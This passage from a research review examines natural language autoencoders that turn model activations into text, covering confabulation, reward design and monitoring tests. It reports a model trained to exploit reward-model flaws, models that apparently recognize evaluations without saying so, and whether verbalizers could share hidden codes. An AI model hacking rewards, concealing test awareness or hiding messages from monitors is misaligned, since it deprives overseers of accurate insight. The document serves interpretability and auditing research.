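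FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. In some early runs that skipped the supervised stage, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even though FVE rose.

### What the reward leaves uncorrected

The second stage gives the verbalizer feedback from real activations, which the hospital's student never gets from its summaries. But the reward depends on whether the reconstructor can use a description, and a consistently false description, such as "red" for every black cat, can still be fully usable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

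Two researchers tested how much the starting text matters by changing Claude's guesses and training a new NLA on each version. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites their study. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 documents. The NLA trained on ordinary guesses reached an FVE of 0.70.

First, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. The verbalizer learned to end every description with it. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total, the sentence had disappeared completely.

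Then they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves. For example, it compared the momentum of a list to the city's merchant networks. This also faded, with mentions of Carthage falling to 9% of descriptions within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. At the end, two of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed affection for it.

In the third version, Claude had to make false statements related to the passage. For an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After the verbalizers were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 split their descriptions of 1,000 new passages into claims and scored each claim against its passage. The researchers call a claim that fits the passage "plausible" because nobody knows what the activation contains.

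| | Ordinary guesses | Deliberately false guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after supervised training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, though one made plausible claims about ten times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning barely improved the false one and made the ordinary one worse. (The first row is higher than the 0.3 to 0.4 in the original work, apparently because it measures reconstruction from Claude's text and not from the verbalizer's.)

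The Carthage sentence and the false claims probably fared differently because the false claims changed with the passage, so they could help the reconstructor tell activations apart. The Carthage sentence appeared in every description, so it couldn't help, and it used up space in a text limited to 150 tokens. Claude also usually quoted the passage's last words correctly even when it had to lie about everything else, and those words matter a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA that started from only the last paragraph of each guess, which described the end of the passage, still reached 0.67.

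In a quick follow-up, one of the researchers had the verbalizer start by trying to quote the last 64 word fragments of the passage. This version also reached 0.67, about the same as a new baseline, and kept writing imitations of the passage instead of lists of features. So the starting text can determine both the form of the descriptions and how many of their claims are plausible, while hardly changing the score that training optimises.

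A bias that depends on the input is therefore more worrying than a constant one. Suppose Opus 4.5 tended to write that a model suspects it is being tested whenever a passage looks like an exam question. The reconstructor could use that phrase as a sign of exam-like text, so the reward would not train the verbalizer to drop it, even when the model suspected nothing.

The study is limited to one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration for that model. It also reports that the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, was far more accurate, with plausible claims 64% of the time about themes, 28% about named things and 24% about details. Yet that NLA's FVE was 0.61, lower than the small model's 0.70, which is another reason not to choose between NLAs by reconstruction alone.

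### Useful descriptions full of false claims

Normally trained NLAs also often produce unsupported claims, which researchers in this field call *confabulations*. These correspond to the fabrications in the hospital's summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the false claims are usually related to the passage's subject. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more often true.

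They had some reason to expect training to reduce confabulation, because deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that the rate rose. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. One language-model judge answered questions about the original text using only the description, and another compared the description's claims with that text.

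| Released NLA | Properties of the text identified | True continuation picked from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, only 7.4% of claims had support, very close to the 7.6% in the initialization study, though the judges and texts were different.

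A description can be mostly false and still useful because its wrong details are often related to the right ones. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", which are wrong but show that the text is about someone's real name, and get some of the letters right. A reader could use this description to learn the text's theme, but not the singer's name.

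Lek and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions contain more than a text's theme. They paired texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", then asked the judge who lent the book. After supervised training, the judge gave the right answer roughly two to three times as much probability with the correct description as with the description of the other text. A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning raised this ratio to between three and eleven. Reinforcement learning therefore added specific information as well as false claims. During training, FVE rose together with an index that combines unsupported claims and writing defects, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 for the three models. But any two quantities that rise over the same training run will be correlated, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction requires more confabulation.

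*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a description helps to tell a true account from a slightly altered one. For 40 conversations, the reconstructor had to choose between each activation's own description and descriptions from other conversations. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. In a second test, another model changed a single claim in the description, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor then chose the original only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which isn't clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

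This result seems serious because the reconstructor had the real activation to compare with, which no human overseer has, but Denamganaï's test assumes that the original description is true. The NLA belongs to the Qwen2.5-7B family, where Lek and colleagues found support for fewer than one claim in ten. If the altered claim was already false, there was no reason to expect the original description to beat the altered one. A better test would first select claims that the conversation confirms.

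In the test, rewording a description without changing its meaning did only 2.1% as much damage as swapping in a description from another conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly. The verbalizer and reconstructor therefore don't seem to rely on a code hidden in the exact wording, though they can still share a convention in which a wrong name stands for a right theme.

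### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward. Since activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the squared distance between an activation $H$ and a guess $u$ is $2-2\,H\cdot u$. Averaged over all the activations that fit a description $z$, it is $2-2\,\mu(z)\cdot u$, where $\mu(z)$ is their mean. The best guess points in the direction of the mean and has an expected error of

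$$2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

The best achievable score therefore depends only on the mean. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The accurate but incomplete description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west cancel out, so the mean is zero and the error is 2, the same as with no description.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either east or north, the description "east or west" identifies it as east and earns a reward. The table compares the two methods. The behaviour score measures how well a judge can predict from the description whether the model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

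| Model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Behaviour score, standard | Behaviour score, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 73.6 | 69.6 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on all three models, though most of its claims were still unsupported. Its results on predicting behaviour were mixed. Averaged over the later part of training, the rate of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after supervised training, so the new reward mainly kept the rate from rising further. Many of the remaining unsupported claims may come from the first stage, which Flow-NLA still uses. The judges were all language models, and Lek and colleagues warn that other differences between the runs could explain some of the improvement.

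A more direct remedy is to reward true details. In a small experiment on one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, a researcher added a fact-checking score to the reward, which measured the share of names, numbers and similar specifics in the description that also appear in the original text. Over 800 further training steps, the score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE barely changed (0.413 to 0.419). This suggests that the false details weren't necessary for reconstruction, although the reconstructor did rely on them. Swapping the specifics in the earlier descriptions for others of the same kind had lowered FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the abstract content had lowered it by only 0.072.

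The check counts only exact matches, so a description can get full marks for a correct name in a false sentence. It also rewards the verbalizer for repeating the input, which an overseer already has. A claim such as "the model suspects it is being tested" contains no name or number to check, so the score doesn't make such claims more accurate.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, avoid guesses in the first stage. Their system, AVPO, learns to reproduce the original text from the activation at the text's last word fragment. It then goes through preference training, the method Tencent used for captions, with rewards for preserving the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. A separate model answers questions using only the recovered text, so a person can see whether a wrong answer came from an error in that text or from the model answering the question.

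Preference training raised a small AVPO model's score on questions about the text from 0.389 to 0.624, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The best existing method scored 0.492. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text it hadn't been trained on.

| Method | Invented a patient name | Correct name | Correct sex | Age within two years |
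|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three methods trained on questions and answers | 87–99% | 1–9% | 99–100% | 32–39% |
| AVPO before preference training | 6% | 0% | 96% | 49% |
| AVPO after preference training | 10% | 3% | 70% | 27% |

AVPO usually left the name out when it couldn't recover it, as the hospital would want its own generator to do. Preference training doesn't explain this, because the rate of invented names was already 6% without it. Preference training also reduced the system's accuracy on the patient's sex to the level of guessing without any text. In the version that scored 0.624, more than a third of the recovered texts were highly repetitive. Zhao and colleagues didn't include an NLA in these comparisons, and a method that recovers the input text has a different goal from one meant to reveal how the model interprets it.

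### Evidence that the descriptions are about the model

Some of the best evidence for NLAs comes from cases where they led to a discovery that other methods could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the NLA's descriptions for one such prompt, which mentioned vodka, and found references to the user being Russian even before that word appeared. They then suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched for them.

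In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the calculator's different result. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this.

The researchers could also change the model's behaviour by editing a description. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, changed related words to match, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time. The result shows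 that the reconstructor connects the word "rabbit" with something the model uses, but not that the other claims in the description are true.

The evidence on whether the model recognizes tests without saying so is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random word fragments from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions of the model's activations mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of responses met this criterion in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. In real coding sessions, 4% of responses also met it.

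Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate of detected awareness. This could mean that the verbalizer detects real awareness, or that it learned to mention tests whenever the text looks like one. In a stronger check, adding a "being tested" direction to the model's activations raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate. This happened on all six evaluations tried, including some where the model never wrote about being tested. The verbalizer must therefore respond to more than the prompt. Even so, the rates are useful only for comparisons, since on one blackmail scenario the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it.

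The most practical test was an audit, in which an AI agent had to discover why a model behaved oddly. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned about these flaws from invented documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

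### Whose knowledge is in the description?

In this audit, the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had already learned the content of the same invented documents. When it wrote about "known reward model biases", the information may have come from the activation, or the activation may only have triggered what the verbalizer had already learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer's starting weights contained this knowledge. The discovery is valuable to an auditor either way, but if the knowledge came from the verbalizer, the description doesn't show what the target was processing at that moment.

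Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, investigated this problem in two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT. They call information *privileged* if someone can learn it from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They first ran a standard test, with questions such as which currency a country uses, by giving a language model the input text without any activations.

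| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Neither method did better on average than the text alone, so a good score on this test is not evidence that a method has access to the model's internals. This comparison works like the no-text baseline, except that it removes the activation instead of the text.

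Li and colleagues then trained target models on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizers had not been trained on. When the people's tastes and origins matched the stereotypes attached to their names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the facts were shuffled among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and LIT's answers fitted the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. Accuracy was 0% when both the names and the facts were made up. When the verbalizer had learned about the people and the target had not, the verbalizer still gave the "right" answers 12 to 45% of the time.

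These experiments didn't include NLAs, whose verbalizers get feedback from reconstruction, but they suggest a good control for the audit. Auditors could run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that was never exposed to the invented documents. If the descriptions still mention the Oxford study, that knowledge comes from the verbalizer.

### Training a model to explain itself

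Training on text based on measurements of the model is one way around the problem of a thin source. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own *features*, which are directions in its activations that respond to a particular kind of text, such as names of cities. The training labels came from automated methods that describe the text on which each feature is active. These labels are noisy, but they are based on evidence about the feature, unlike Opus's guesses.

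A second model uses each description to predict where the feature will be active, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100. The two versions of the self-trained model scored 45.1 and 45.6 on features left out of training, while the existing labels for those features scored 43.3. The gap is small, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8, but it is another case of a student outperforming its labels, probably because some of the labels' errors were random.

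Qwen3-8B, a model from a different family, scored only 40.6 after the same training. The gap was much larger on whole activations, which neither model had trained on, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 and Qwen scored 21.1. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. However, the older Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself (44.6 on features and 49.3 on activations), so having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model.

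They also trained models to predict the results of experiments. The explainer was given a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and had to say whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted its own answers exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B with the same training and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without it. Because the explainer was given the question, a copy of Qwen may have succeeded partly by answering it again rather than by inspecting its own workings. But every training label recorded what Qwen actually did when the researchers removed the hint, so no label depended on a language model's guess.
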